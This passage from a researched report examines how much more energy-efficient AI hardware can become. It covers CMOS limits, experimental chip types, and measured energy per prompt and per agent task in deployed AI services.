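| Sending a 16-bit number across a chip | about 9,600 fJ | 64 |
| Reading a 16-bit number from DRAM | about 80,000 fJ | 530 |
| Sending a 16-bit number to another chip | 16,000–160,000 fJ | 110–1,100 |

The DRAM figure is based on sources from 2011 and 2014. The memory beside a modern AI chip is more efficient, but not by enough to change the order of the rows. A chip has to use each number it reads from memory several hundred times before the arithmetic takes as much energy as the reading. Training comes close because it multiplies large blocks of numbers. A model writing a reply has to reread most of its stored values for every word or so, and it uses each value far fewer times per read unless the operator serves many people at once.

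The H100's 700 fJ per operation at full speed supports the same conclusion. If the arithmetic takes about 150 fJ, it uses only about a fifth of the chip's power, and the rest goes to moving data, control circuits and other overhead.

Smaller transistors have made this imbalance worse. A transistor needs less energy as it shrinks, but a wire's capacitance depends mainly on its length and the ratio of its width to its spacing, so shrinking everything leaves the capacitance per metre almost unchanged. It has stayed at about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ farads per metre since at least 2007. Ho and colleagues cite a 2004 study by Magen and colleagues in which wires already accounted for half the energy a microprocessor used for switching, and Ho's group thinks the share has since grown.

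### Weak points in the model

The model's most questionable assumption is that every wire is as short as those inside an arithmetic unit. Its longest wire is 190 nanometres, whereas an H100 is almost 3 centimetres across. At the middle of the model's ranges for capacitance and voltage, sending one bit over one centimetre would take about 38 fJ, compared with a central estimate of 0.2 fJ for a whole 4-bit operation. To keep long-distance traffic from using most of the energy, a chip would have to perform at least 180 operations for every bit it moved one centimetre. Designers might manage that for large matrix multiplications by keeping data close to where the chip uses it, but probably not for all AI work.

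The voltage range is also optimistic. At room temperature, the current through a conventional transistor can change at most tenfold for every 60 millivolts, so with a supply of 0.1 V, a transistor that is on passes at most about 46 times as much current as one that is off. Circuits also slow down at low voltage, so current leaks for longer during each operation and wastes energy. Ho and colleagues cite experiments in which total energy was lowest near 0.2 V, and an argument that practical chips need 0.5 V. They also estimated leakage separately from voltage, so the model leaves out leakage in the low-voltage designs where leakage would matter most.

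Industry is still close to the top of the range. Lammers reports in *Semiconductor Digest* that the transistors in N2, a recent manufacturing process from the chip maker TSMC, work especially well below 0.6 V. According to *The Incredible Shrinking Transistor*, getting below 0.3 V at an acceptable speed will take a "revolutionary new transistor". Setting the model's voltage to 0.5 V raises the wire energy about fourfold and reduces the factor of 207 to a little under 100.

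The model also treats physically linked quantities as separate. Ho and colleagues allowed for connections between some of them but did not know the direction of each connection, so they chose the strength at random and reversed the direction in half the draws. This widens the range of results but does not rule out impossible combinations. For example, a transistor that switched at 0.6 V with only 3 × 10⁻²⁰ joules would move less than one electron.

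### Lower estimates from industry roadmaps

Semiconductor companies and researchers publish roadmaps of what they expect to manufacture over the next 15 years or so, and these leave much less room for improvement. In *Limits of CMOS and Prospects for Adiabatic/Reversible CMOS*, Frank and Edwards (2023) used the 2022 International Roadmap for Devices and Systems and found that the energy efficiency of basic logic would only double by 2037. They thought a further fourfold gain might be possible before thermal noise became a problem, for a total gain of about eightfold.

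This is far below 207, mainly because Frank and Edwards start from realistic logic gates. A gate has to drive its own wiring and the inputs of several other gates, which they estimate takes 30 to 40 times the energy of a bare transistor. They expect the energy of a typical logic signal to stop falling at around 0.2 fJ, or 70,000 times the Landauer limit. In the middle of Ho and colleagues' ranges, switching one transistor and its wire takes about 0.0004 fJ. A logic signal usually operates several transistors, which explains part, but not most, of this 500-fold difference.

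The two estimates come much closer together if the model uses industry's numbers. The roadmap's engineers expect no fall in wire capacitance, a gate spacing of 38 nanometres in 2037 and a voltage of 0.6 V. With 300 wires per operation, the formula gives about 4 fJ per 4-bit operation, nearly all of it for charging wires. After the same conversion to 16 bits, a chip with these numbers would be only about ten times as efficient as the H100.

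A newer roadmap seems to give no more reason to expect shorter wires. Tom's Hardware reports that the 2026 roadmap from the Belgian research centre imec expects the spacing of transistor gates to stop shrinking in 2030, although it projects new generations of transistors until at least 2038. Chip makers plan to fit more transistors into the same area by stacking them, which could still shorten some wires.

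Roadmaps describe what engineers expect to be able to manufacture at a reasonable cost, not physical limits. Chips could exceed the roadmap's projected efficiency by running at a lower voltage. Frank and Edwards calculate that conventional CMOS at about 0.25 V would be roughly six times as efficient as the roadmap's final generation at its normal voltage. But the chips would be slower, so the owner would have to buy more of them to do the same work.

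Better chip design could also contribute, because Frank and Edwards's factor of eight covers only the basic logic. They compared two supercomputers that were world-leading in their day, ASCI Red from 1997 and Frontier from 2022. Frontier was about 41,600 times more efficient, with a factor of 200 coming from better devices and a factor of 208 from everything else. AI chip designers have already made many of the equivalent savings, so another factor of 200 from design is unlikely, but the total efficiency gain for whole chips should still be more than eightfold.

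Some forecasts of AI progress nevertheless use the higher figure. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) uses the factor of 200 for progress within CMOS and estimates that the Landauer limit is more than six orders of magnitude away. A factor of 200 is a reasonable guess for an ideal CMOS chip, but forecasts for the chips companies will actually build should be closer to 10 or 20 unless voltages fall substantially.

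Slow progress in efficiency would also make heat a bigger problem. On the 2022 roadmap, chips could have enough transistors by 2037 to do about 15 times as much switching per square millimetre. If efficiency only doubled, each square millimetre would give off about eight times as much heat, and a GPU the size of an H100 would draw 5,600 watts instead of 700. To avoid this, designers would have to run the transistors at about a seventh of the speed.

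### How far the remaining room would go

At the H100's peak efficiency, the chips alone would use 19 gigawatt-hours to perform 10²⁶ 16-bit operations, about the size of a leading training run. A 200-fold efficiency gain, which would reach Ho and colleagues' limit, would cut that to 94 megawatt-hours, about as much electricity as nine American households use in a year.

If chips became 207 times as efficient overnight and the performance of leading AI supercomputers kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the supercomputers' power use would return to its old level in less than six years. With a tenfold efficiency gain, it would take two and a half years. The large disagreement over the CMOS limit therefore amounts to a little over three years of growth in supercomputer performance.

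The gain would arrive gradually. If efficiency took 16 years to rise 207-fold while performance kept growing 2.5-fold a year, the leading system would need about 10,000 times as much power. Starting from the 300 megawatts of Colossus, that is 3 terawatts, nearly the world's average electricity use today. So growth in computation will almost certainly have to slow before CMOS reaches its limit.

Ho and colleagues also calculated that CMOS could never do more than about 10³⁵ 16-bit operations in a year with all the primary energy the world used in 2021, including fuel for transport and heating. That is a billion times the size of a training run of 10²⁶ operations, but if training runs grew 2.5-fold a year, a single run would reach it in 23 years.

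## Prototypes of other kinds of hardware

Several kinds of experimental hardware could in principle use less energy than any CMOS chip, or approach the CMOS limit sooner than ordinary chips will. Their developers report efficiency gains of 100 to 10,000 times over GPUs, but most of these figures come from simulations or projections, and many cover only one component. Measured gains over conventional hardware are mostly fivefold or less, and some working systems are less efficient than a GPU.

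### Component gains and system gains

Suppose that arithmetic takes 20% of a system's energy, roughly its share in an H100, and that a new device makes arithmetic free. The other 80% remains, so the total falls by only 20% and each joule does 1.25 times as much work. More generally, if a component takes a fraction f of the energy and becomes g times as efficient, then

**new energy ÷ old energy = (1 − f) + f ÷ g**

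With f at 20%, a tenfold gain in the component saves 18% of the total, and a thousandfold gain saves just under 20%. The saving is smaller for a whole data centre. GPUs use about 41% of the power at a leading site, so arithmetic that used no energy would save about 8% of the site's power, or 11% if cooling and electrical losses shrank in proportion.

*Conditional Dynamical Systems for Image Generation* (2026) gives an extreme case, based on circuit simulations. A network of simple physical elements settles into a pattern, and a conventional neural network called a decoder turns the pattern into an image. The physical core uses about 0.11 microjoules per image, less than 2% of the 5.9-microjoule total with an efficient decoder. With the decoder on a GPU, the total rises to millijoules, roughly 10,000 times the energy of the core. Most of the GPU image generators in the comparison still use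 far more.

Researchers' energy figures also measure different things. *RRAM-Based Neuromorphic Devices for Artificial-Intelligence Hardware* lists four quantities that researchers often confuse: the energy to write a memory cell, to read it, to do one multiplication and addition, and to run the whole system. The usual unit of efficiency is TOPS/W, trillions of operations per second per watt, which equals trillions of operations per joule. The H100's peak is about 1.4 TOPS/W in 16-bit arithmetic.

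### Reversible and adiabatic logic

Unlike ordinary CMOS, which charges and drains its wires abruptly, adiabatic logic raises the voltage gradually, so that little energy turns into heat in the transistors, and then returns the charge to the power supply for reuse. If a circuit has resistance R and capacitance C, and the voltage takes a time T to rise to V, then

**energy lost per ramp ≈ CV² × RC ÷ T**

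as long as T is much longer than RC. Running the circuit at half speed therefore halves the energy per operation. It also halves the number of operations per second, so power falls to a quarter, and two slow circuits can do the original work with half the power. This suits AI because its calculations split easily between processors, according to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?* (2025).

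The drawback is that cutting power tenfold only by slowing the circuits down requires ten times as many chips, and chips already cost far more than electricity. This approach could still make sense for a company with plenty of chips and a small grid connection. Leakage also limits how slowly the circuits can usefully run.

Besides changing voltages gradually, the circuit must avoid erasing information. Ordinary addition erases some because a result of 4 could come from 2 and 2 or from 1 and 3. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM proposed running a calculation forwards, saving the answer, then running it backwards to clear the intermediate results without erasing information. This takes twice as long, but in 1989 he found a way to save much of the extra time by using slightly more memory.

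*RENESIS* (2026) describes a software tool of the same name that converts ordinary circuit designs into reversible adiabatic ones. The paper points out that an adiabatic gate that still erases a bit loses the full CV² of its signal, not just the Landauer limit.

Measured savings are still small. *Design of Reversible Computing Systems; Large Logic, Languages, and Circuits* (2023) cites a tenfold saving in simulations of older adiabatic circuits and a roughly fivefold saving in measurements of similar ones. In August 2025, the London company Vaire Computing tested a more complete chip, Ice River, which combines reversible logic with an on-chip resonator, a circuit that passes energy back and forth. The chip used about 30% less energy than a regular chip doing the same computation, according to Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*.

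Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing*, a summary of an EE Times report, adds that the chip ran at 500 megahertz. It was 1.77 times as efficient as a conventional circuit when driving a set of capacitors and 1.41 times as efficient when driving an adder. Simulations had predicted a factor of two. A factor of 1.41 is a 29% saving, so the two accounts agree. This gain equals about one year of the usual progress in AI chips, though the chip was made with a 22-nanometre process, several generations older than the H100's.

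Most of the difficulty is in the resonator. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, wrote on the forum Hacker News as mikepfrank that the logic cuts energy use by a factor of 10,000 or more in simulations if the power supply delivers ideal waveforms. He called efficient energy recovery the whole challenge. If a resonator loses a tenth of the energy in every cycle, the chip can be at most ten times as efficient as a conventional one, however good its logic.

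Ice River's logic consists only of simple circuits such as adders and shift registers. Vaire told eeNews Europe that its second chip would aim for competitive power, performance and area (*Vaire tips reversible resonator circuit to recycle 50% of energy*). The company plans a commercially competitive chip for 2027 or 2028, according to FirstPrinciples, which also cites theoretical estimates of a 4,000-fold gain. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that the technology would take a long time to become mainstream.

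### Analog computing in memory

Reading a number from main memory can take hundreds of times as much energy as multiplying it. Analog in-memory computing avoids most of this energy use for a model's weights, the numbers set during training. A grid of memory cells stores each weight as an electrical conductance, and the chip applies the inputs as voltages along the rows. Each cell passes a current equal to its voltage times its conductance, and the currents in each column add up on a shared wire. The grid thus multiplies a list of inputs by a matrix of weights without moving the weights.

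The rest of the computer is digital, so the chip must convert the inputs to voltages and the results back to numbers. The output converters often take up to 60% of the energy and nearly 80% of the area of these accelerators, according to *Efficient In-Memory Acceleration of Sparse Block Diagonal LLMs* (2025). Each extra bit of precision requires the converter to distinguish voltages half as far apart, so the noise voltage must halve and the noise power must fall to a quarter. When noise limits the precision, the converter needs about four times the power for each extra bit, according to *Memristor Technologies for Dynamic Vision Sensors* (2026).

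Efficiency figures for analog circuits therefore mean little unless the precision is also given. *A Reconfigurable Computing In-Memory Macro with Charge-sharing-based Weighted Accumulator* (2026) reports 1,023 TOPS/W for a circuit with 1-bit inputs and outputs and 2-bit weights. With 7-bit inputs and outputs and 4-bit weights, the same circuit achieves 8.4 TOPS/W, 122 times less.

The largest reported gain from a fabricated analog chip is on the narrow task of finding objects in images. *Memristive In‐Memory Object Detection with 128 Mb C‐Doped Ge2Sb2Te5 PCM Chip* reports 4,180 times the energy efficiency of GPUs. The chip holds 128 million bits, so a language model with a trillion 4-bit weights would need about 30,000 chips, which would have to exchange intermediate results. GPUs are also a weak baseline for small models, which can leave much of a GPU idle.

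For language models, *SMART-AIMC* (2026) estimates that analog hardware is 7 to 10 times as efficient as 8-bit digital hardware. The estimate covers only the linear projections, in which the model multiplies its input by fixed weights. If linear projections took 60% of a model's energy, a tenfold gain would make the whole model about 2.2 times as efficient.

Attention, the step in which a model compares each new piece of text with earlier ones, is harder to run in analog memory because the stored numbers keep changing. Many analog memories are too slow to rewrite and wear out too quickly. In *Analog in-memory computing attention mechanism for fast and energy-efficient large language models*, Leroux, Manea and colleagues (2025) designed a circuit that stores these numbers as charge on capacitors and passes results between two grids as timed pulses, without conventional output converters. In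 simulations, it used up to 10,000 times less energy than a GPU for attention alone. The design covers the most recent 1,024 pieces of text in each layer and stores numbers at 3-bit precision. After some retraining, a model using it matched the accuracy of GPT-2, a model from 2019.

### Optical links and optical multiplication

Light can carry data without charging a wire, so the energy needed depends much less on distance. Optical links between chips are the closest of these technologies to widespread use in AI data centres. The American company Lightmatter showed four racks of production hardware in 2025, according to its *Building What Comes Next*. Optical links directly save only the energy used for communication. Switches and other computing equipment outside the servers use about 9% of a leading site's power. Faster links could also reduce the time that GPUs spend waiting for data.

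Light can also do the multiplication. A light source encodes an input as brightness, a modulator lets through a fraction of the light equal to the weight, and a detector adds the light from many modulators. As with analog memory, the chip usually needs converters at its input and output.

Lightmatter has also built the most capable optical processor of this kind, with four cores that each hold a 128-by-128 matrix. Dumé (2025) reports in *Photonic computer chips perform as well as purely electronic counterparts, say researchers* that it runs established image and language models with accuracy comparable to that of electronic chips. According to Lightmatter's *A New Kind of Computer*, it performs 65.5 trillion 16-bit operations per second using 78 watts of electrical power and 1.6 watts of optical power. But its efficiency is then 0.82 TOPS/W, only about 60% of the H100's rated efficiency.

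Meyer, Dijkstra and colleagues (2026) built a smaller machine that does the addition with light as well (*Deep neural network inference on an integrated, reconfigurable photonic tensor processor*). Kalinin, Gladrow and colleagues (2025) built a machine at Microsoft that combines optics with analog electronics (*Analog optical computer for AI inference and combinatorial optimization*). *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* describes a third design, which sends light beams through open space instead of along a chip.

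| System | Efficiency (TOPS/W) | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H200, 8-bit | 5.65 | Manufacturer's rating, which counts skipped zeros |
| Lightmatter, 16-bit | 0.82 | Measured |
| Meyer and colleagues | 0.022 | Projected power for the existing 9-by-3 core |
| *High-clockrate free-space optical in-memory computing* | About 3 | Estimated, with suitable electronics |
| The same design, scaled up | 500 | Projected |
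| Kalinin and colleagues, 8-bit | 500 | Projected for 100 million weights |

Converters and amplifiers use most of the energy in Meyer's machine, and the optical core uses little. Larger cores would help because an n-by-n core does n² multiplications with about 2n converters. The existing core does 27 multiplications with 12 input and output channels, or 2.25 per channel. To match the H200's rating through size alone, it would need about 250 times as many multiplications per channel, which means a core of roughly 1,150 by 1,150. Noise is also a problem. The average error is 19% in a single pass and 11% after averaging four passes.

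Kalinin and colleagues avoid most conversions between analog and digital by sending the signal around a loop of optics and analog electronics and reading it only after it has settled. Each pass around the loop takes about 20 nanoseconds. This works only for models designed to settle on a stable answer, and today's leading language models are not designed that way. The machine they built has 16 light sources and 256 weights, while their projection assumes about 400,000 times as many weights.

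### Superconducting logic

Superconductors carry current without resistance. Superconducting logic typically represents bits as pulses of magnetic flux, and at a current of 0.1 milliamperes each switching event releases about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ joules. That is a thousandth of the 0.2 femtojoules (2 × 10⁻¹⁶ joules) that Frank and Edwards expect for a typical signal in future CMOS.

But most of these circuits must stay at about 4 kelvin, and refrigeration uses up most of the advantage. Even an ideal refrigerator in a room at 300 kelvin needs (300 − 4) ÷ 4 = 74 joules of work to remove each joule of heat. Large real ones achieve at best about 30% of the ideal efficiency, so they need about 250 joules. This reduces the thousandfold advantage to about fourfold, before counting the energy to move data between the cold processor and memory at room temperature. Compact superconducting memory is also hard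 to make, and engineers have so far built only small processors.

Reversible designs could reduce the heat further. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) models reversible circuits powered through superconducting inductors and finds that 29/30 of the energy carries over from one clock cycle to the next, a simulated 30-fold saving. That saving would not on its own offset the energy used for refrigeration at 4 kelvin. The circuits would be more useful in equipment that has to be cold anyway, such as the control circuits of some quantum computers.

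### Probabilistic and thermodynamic chips

Ordinary chips use energy to keep thermal noise from flipping their bits. Probabilistic chips, which some companies call thermodynamic, make use of random flips. Their basic unit is often a p-bit, which switches between 0 and 1 with odds that depend on its neighbours. A network of p-bits produces random samples from a probability distribution that the programmer sets through the connections between them. Image generators and some optimisation methods need many such samples.

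*Programmable Probabilistic Computer with 1,000,000 p-bits* (Aadit, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine built from 18 reprogrammable chips that makes a trillion p-bit updates a second. On spin glasses, a standard hard problem from physics, its solutions improved at about the same rate per round of updates as a GPU's. A smaller six-chip machine drew 150 to 180 watts while making 2.5 trillion updates a second, or roughly 60 to 70 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per update. Digital circuits generate the random numbers in both machines, so any energy advantage over a GPU would come mainly from storing the connection strengths beside the p-bits, not from using thermal noise. Custom chips should use less energy per update, since reprogrammable ones are inefficient.

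The American company Extropic uses the noise of ordinary transistors. Its *From One to One Billion* (2026) announces Z1, a chip with 269,568 p-bits that should draw less than a watt. Extropic has finished the design for manufacture and plans early access in 2027. It projects up to 10,000 times the efficiency of a GPU on suitable workloads. *Thermalizing Stochastic Programs* (2026) cites simulations in which such chips use between a ten-thousandth and a millionth of a GPU's energy.

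Another American company, Normal Computing, has designed a chip called CN101 for random sampling and for solving systems of linear equations. The company plans a successor for larger image-generating models in 2026 and one for video in late 2027 or early 2028.

It is unclear how much of AI's workload these chips could take over. Language models use random sampling only to choose each word or part of a word, after billions of multiplications, so even sampling that used no energy would barely reduce their total energy use. To benefit from the chips, developers would have to switch to new kinds of models that do most of their work by sampling, and no one has shown that such models can match the leading ones.

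### The human brain

The human brain runs on about 20 watts, a thirty-fifth of what an H100 can draw, so general intelligence is physically possible with very little power. Extropic uses the brain as an argument for moving away from digital hardware, and *Developing a world-first thermodynamic computing chip* (2026), from the British research agency ARIA, makes a similar case for the agency's support of CN101.

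The argument does not show how much more efficient AI chips can become, because there is no agreed way to convert brain activity into FLOP. Suppose a brain has 10¹⁴ synapses (connections between nerve cells) and each passes one signal a second. If a signal counts as one operation, the brain performs 5 × 10¹² operations per joule, only about 2.4 times the 16-bit efficiency of Nvidia's GB200. If imitating a signal takes 100 FLOP, the figure is 5 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per joule, above Ho and colleagues' central estimate of the CMOS limit. The true number could be higher if chemical processes inside the cells also contribute to thinking, or lower if much of the brain's activity does not.

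The conversion is no better in the other direction. If a person takes a minute to multiply two four-digit numbers, their brain uses 1,200 joules, more than 10¹⁵ times the energy an H100 uses for one 16-bit operation.

Energy use can also be compared per task instead of per FLOP, and by that measure AI may already use less energy than a brain on some tasks. A typical ChatGPT query takes about 0.3 watt-hours, as much as a brain uses in 54 seconds. If a person takes ten minutes to write an equally good answer, their brain uses about 11 times as much. But this comparison leaves out the energy for training the model and for raising the person, and an AI agent's task can take far more energy than a chatbot's reply.

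## Energy per task in deployed AI services

The most detailed measurement of a working AI service comes from Google. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (Elsworth, Huang et al., 2025) reported that the median text prompt to the Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours (Wh) in May 2025. A year earlier, it used 33 times as much. AI chips get only about 40% more energy-efficient each year, so better chips can't explain most of the drop.

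### What Google counted

Google's engineers measured electricity at the power supplies of the machines that ran Gemini, added cooling and other overhead, and divided the total by the number of prompts. They included the smaller models that sort prompts and rank answers.

| Where the energy went | Wh per median prompt | Share |
|---|---|---|
| AI chips at work | 0.14 | 58% |
| Ordinary processors and memory in the same machines | 0.06 | 25% |
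| Idle machines kept ready for busy periods and failures | 0.02 | 10% |
| Cooling and other data centre overhead | 0.02 | 8% |

Earlier studies mostly counted only the AI chips. When Google did the same, and included only the most efficient tenth of its data centres, its figure fell to 0.10 Wh. The full count leaves out training, data storage, the user's device and the internet connection. It also leaves out network traffic inside the data centre, which the engineers considered negligible for a text prompt.

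Google's "median" of 0.24 Wh per prompt is the average for one of the models behind Gemini, rather than the middle value among individual prompts. Google calculated the average energy per prompt for each model, ranked the models by that average, and reported the figure for the model that answered the middle prompt. The reported figure can therefore jump when traffic moves between models. For example, a service might send 51% of its prompts to a large model that uses 5 Wh per prompt and 49% to a small one that uses 0.2 Wh. Moving 2% of all prompts to the small model would cut the median calculated this way 25-fold, but would cut total energy use by only about 4%.

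It isn't clear how much of the 33-fold fall happened this way. The fall implies that the median Gemini prompt took about 7.9 Wh in May 2024. That is more than double the 2023 estimate of about 3 Wh for a ChatGPT prompt by the researcher Alex de Vries, which Elsworth and colleagues cite, and most later estimates for ChatGPT are near 0.3 Wh. Gemini was probably unusually inefficient at the start, so other companies are unlikely to have matched its gain. Vahdat and Dean also acknowledge in *How much energy does Google’s AI use?* (2025) that no independent party has verified the data.

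Ostrovsky's figure of 0.6 Wh for a free chatbot's reply is two and a half times Google's, partly because it includes a share of the energy used to develop the model. That share depends heavily on how many replies the model produces. Training xAI's Grok 4 reportedly took 0.31 terawatt-hours (TWh), which adds 0.31 Wh to each reply if spread over a trillion replies, or 3.1 Wh if spread over 100 billion. At its reported 2.5 billion prompts a day, ChatGPT would take 400 days to produce a trillion replies.

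### What counts as the same task

The IEA reports that energy per task is falling at least tenfold a year. If chips contributed a factor of 1.4 to that fall, software and better operation contributed at least a factor of seven. Google's result is only weak confirmation of the IEA's figure because, as Ritchie points out, the IEA itself draws on company figures.

How fast energy per task falls depends on what the analyst holds constant. Google held the product constant, measuring energy per Gemini text prompt regardless of what people asked or which model answered. Vahdat and Dean say the answers improved over the year, so the energy for an answer of 2024 quality may have fallen even further. But if users started asking simpler questions, part of the fall didn't come from better efficiency.

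Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, instead held the quality of the answer constant, tracking the lowest cost of reaching a given score on five benchmarks covering mathematics, science and games of skill. That cost fell by 47% a quarter, or about 13-fold a year. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, give the example of a 75% score on GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, reaching that score cost about 30 cents a question with a new OpenAI model. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents a question with another OpenAI model.

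That is a 750-fold fall, or about 80-fold a year, so the example is far from typical. Results vary widely with the choice of test. An earlier analysis by Epoch AI found prices falling 9-fold to 900-fold a year, and *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites estimates of 24.5-fold for one set of mathematics problems and 3.23-fold for a harder set.

Price is also a poor stand-in for energy. The price of an answer covers chips, buildings, staff and profit, and competition can push it down without any change in the computation. Mytton reports in *AI data center energy in 2026* that the Chinese developer DeepSeek cut the price of its V4 model by 75% as an introductory rate. The discount presumably left the energy per answer unchanged.

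A price gives at best an upper limit on energy use. At 10 cents per kilowatt-hour, 0.04 cents buys 4 Wh, so a company that isn't selling at a loss must use less than that per question. The January 2025 price of 30 cents would have bought 3,000 Wh, but the older model almost certainly used a small fraction of that. Still, price and energy use should move in the same direction. Roodman and Bye calculate that the cost of achieving a given score has fallen six times as fast as the cost of computation, so much of the fall probably came from doing less computation per answer, which saves energy.

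### How software saves energy

A language model generates one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the chip has to reread the model's weights for each one. Most energy savings from software come from reading fewer weights or producing more tokens each time the weights are read.

Batching, or answering many users at once, does the second. If reading the weights takes energy W, the batch contains B replies, and each reply needs energy c for its own arithmetic and stored context, then

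**energy per token ≈ W ÷ B + c**

Serving 50 users in one batch cuts each user's share of W to a fiftieth of what it would be for a lone user. Beyond some point, larger batches save little energy because c doesn't shrink, and they make everyone wait longer. Batching probably explains much of the disagreement between published measurements. Elsworth and colleagues point to two benchmarks whose results differed by a factor of six for the same model, Meta's Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights. Some benchmarks run one prompt at a time to keep the comparison simple, which no commercial service would do.

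Batching also prevents engineers from metering a single request, because the chip processes many at once. *Balancing Sustainability And Performance* (2026) therefore measured average energy per token and multiplied it by the length of the reply.

Developers reduce W by using smaller models. In distillation, they train a small model to imitate a large one, as Google did for its Flash models. A small model leaves room in memory for a larger batch, so the savings from model size and batch size compound. Storing the weights at lower precision also reduces W.

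Sparse models, usually called mixture-of-experts models, contain many groups of weights and use only a few groups for each token. Vahdat and Dean say this cuts computation and data movement by a factor of 10 to 100. That compares a sparse model with one of the same size that uses all of its weights for every token, which few companies would want to run. The saving in memory traffic is smaller in a large batch, because different users' tokens need different groups and the chip has to read most of them.

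In speculative decoding, a small model predicts the next few tokens and the large model checks them all in one pass. If the large model accepts three of four proposed tokens, the chip reads the large model's weights once instead of three times. Wrong predictions waste some energy, so the method works best on predictable text.

Google attributes a factor of 23 to improvements in its models and 1.4 to keeping its machines busier, but doesn't say how much each technique contributed. Together these multiply to 32, which means new chips contributed almost nothing unless Google counted their effect under one of the two headings.

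### Reasoning and agents

These savings apply to each token, but newer uses of AI need many more tokens. Reasoning models write out long chains of intermediate steps before they answer. Agents call a model many times per job, using tools such as web search or a code editor between calls, and each call processes a growing record of the work so far.

Long inputs alone can greatly increase the energy a query uses. Our World in Data cites estimates of 2.5 Wh for a query with 7,500 words of input and 40 Wh for one with 75,000. It also cites IEA figures of 1.1 Wh for a standard agent request and around 50 Wh for one with reasoning. On the same basis, a text reply takes 0.05 to 0.3 Wh depending on the model, so an agent request with reasoning uses roughly 170 to 1,000 times as much.

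The 50 Wh figure is a rough estimate. The IEA scaled it up from measurements of single replies, assuming an agent that makes four to six calls, and many agents make far more. It also covers only the GPUs, and Ritchie estimates that total energy use could be up to twice as high. However, the underlying benchmark runs one prompt at a time, which overstates energy use because it omits the savings from batching.

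Direct measurements of agents' energy use are still rare. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) ran a coding agent on a machine with two Nvidia Blackwell GPUs and gave it tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real software bugs. One task took about 2,989 kilojoules, or 830 Wh. The GPUs drew 55% to 59% of the machine's power, so measuring only the GPUs would have missed over 40% of the energy.

The machine ran only the agent, and it used 63 times as much energy per token as the same kind of machine serving many users. The published figures imply that the agent wrote about 51,000 tokens per task. At the shared machine's rate, those tokens would take 13 Wh. A commercial service would use between 13 and 830 Wh per task, because batching would spread the energy of reading weights across users, but the agent would still have to process a growing record and wait for tools.

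Agents also benefit from caching, in which the service stores its work on earlier text and reuses it. *The SIMPLE Law for Energy Cost of LLM Inference* (2026) cites data from GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant. The median request contained 68,000 tokens, compared with about 1,000 for a chatbot. The service had already processed 93% of the Copilot tokens, but the remaining 5,000 were still several times as many as in a chatbot prompt.

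| Task | Energy (Wh) | What the figure covers | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median Gemini text prompt | 0.24 | Whole service, without training | Elsworth and colleagues |
| 100-word prompt to a free chatbot | 0.6 | Includes a share of development | Ostrovsky |
| Standard agent request | 1.1 | GPUs only, estimated | Our World in Data |
| Problem from MATH-500, with reasoning | 15 | Whole machine, one user | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
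| Query with 75,000 words of input | 40 | Estimated | Our World in Data |
| Agent request with reasoning | 50 | GPUs only, estimated | Our World in Data |
| Problem from AIME, a harder mathematics test | 87 | Whole machine, one user | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |
| SWE-bench coding task | 830 | Whole machine, one user | *Where Does the Energy Go?* |

*Towards Energy-Efficient Large Language Model Inference* (2026), a literature review, suggests energy per successful task as a better measure for agents than energy per request. An agent that fails uses electricity and produces nothing, so if each attempt uses 100 Wh and half of them succeed, each success uses 200 Wh on average. The review describes the energy use of agents as largely unexplored.

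### Users, tasks and total energy

Energy per task can fall quickly while the total rises, as this identity makes clear:

**total energy = users × tasks per user × average energy per task**

AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025 than in 2024, according to the IEA. The agency's *Data centre electricity use surged in 2025* reports increases of 17% for all data centres and 3% for global electricity demand. Over about the same period, the main AI companies reported that their active users had tripled. Taken at face value, these figures imply that electricity use per user halved. If the energy for any given task fell tenfold, each user must have received about five times as much AI work, through more tasks or more demanding ones (3 times the users × 5 times the work per user ÷ 10 = 1.5 times the electricity).

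This calculation is rough because the electricity figure includes training and many uses of AI that are not included in user counts. It also doesn't show whether the efficiency gains caused the growth in use, though the history of other technologies can help answer that question.

A small number of energy-intensive tasks can produce this pattern. In the hypothetical service below, each task in the second year takes a tenth of the energy it would have taken in the first, the number of users triples, and 5% of them start sending five agent requests a day.

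| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 100 million | 300 million |
| Chat prompts per day | 1 billion | 3 billion |
| Energy per chat prompt | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh |
| Agent requests per day | None | 75 million |
| Energy per agent request | – | 5 Wh |
| Total energy per day | 300 MWh | 465 MWh |
| Average energy per task | 0.3 Wh | 0.15 Wh |
| Median energy per task | 0.3 Wh | 0.03 Wh |

In the second year, agent requests make up 2.4% of the tasks but use 81% of the energy. The company could truthfully announce that its median task had become ten times as efficient, even though its electricity use rose by 55% that year.

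### Medians and missing data

Elsworth and colleagues chose the median because a few very heavy prompts can distort an average. The median is reasonable for telling a typical user about their own footprint, but wrong for estimating total energy use. In the invented service, multiplying the median by the number of tasks gives 92 MWh a day, a fifth of the true total.

Garland and Heneghan (2026), in *Typical-query energy figures mislead institutional AI electricity demand*, modelled the same problem for Australian universities. In their model, the heaviest 10% of requests use about 60% of the energy, or about 13 times as much per request as the rest. Agents also turn one visible prompt into several hidden model calls. Multiplying a typical figure by the number of prompts therefore underestimates total energy use by a factor of 3.4 at present, and by a factor of about 15 in their scenario for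 heavy use in 2030. The exact factors are uncertain because the mix of tasks is assumed. Even so, a university with 20,000 students would use only about 17 MWh a year for AI, less than two American households use.

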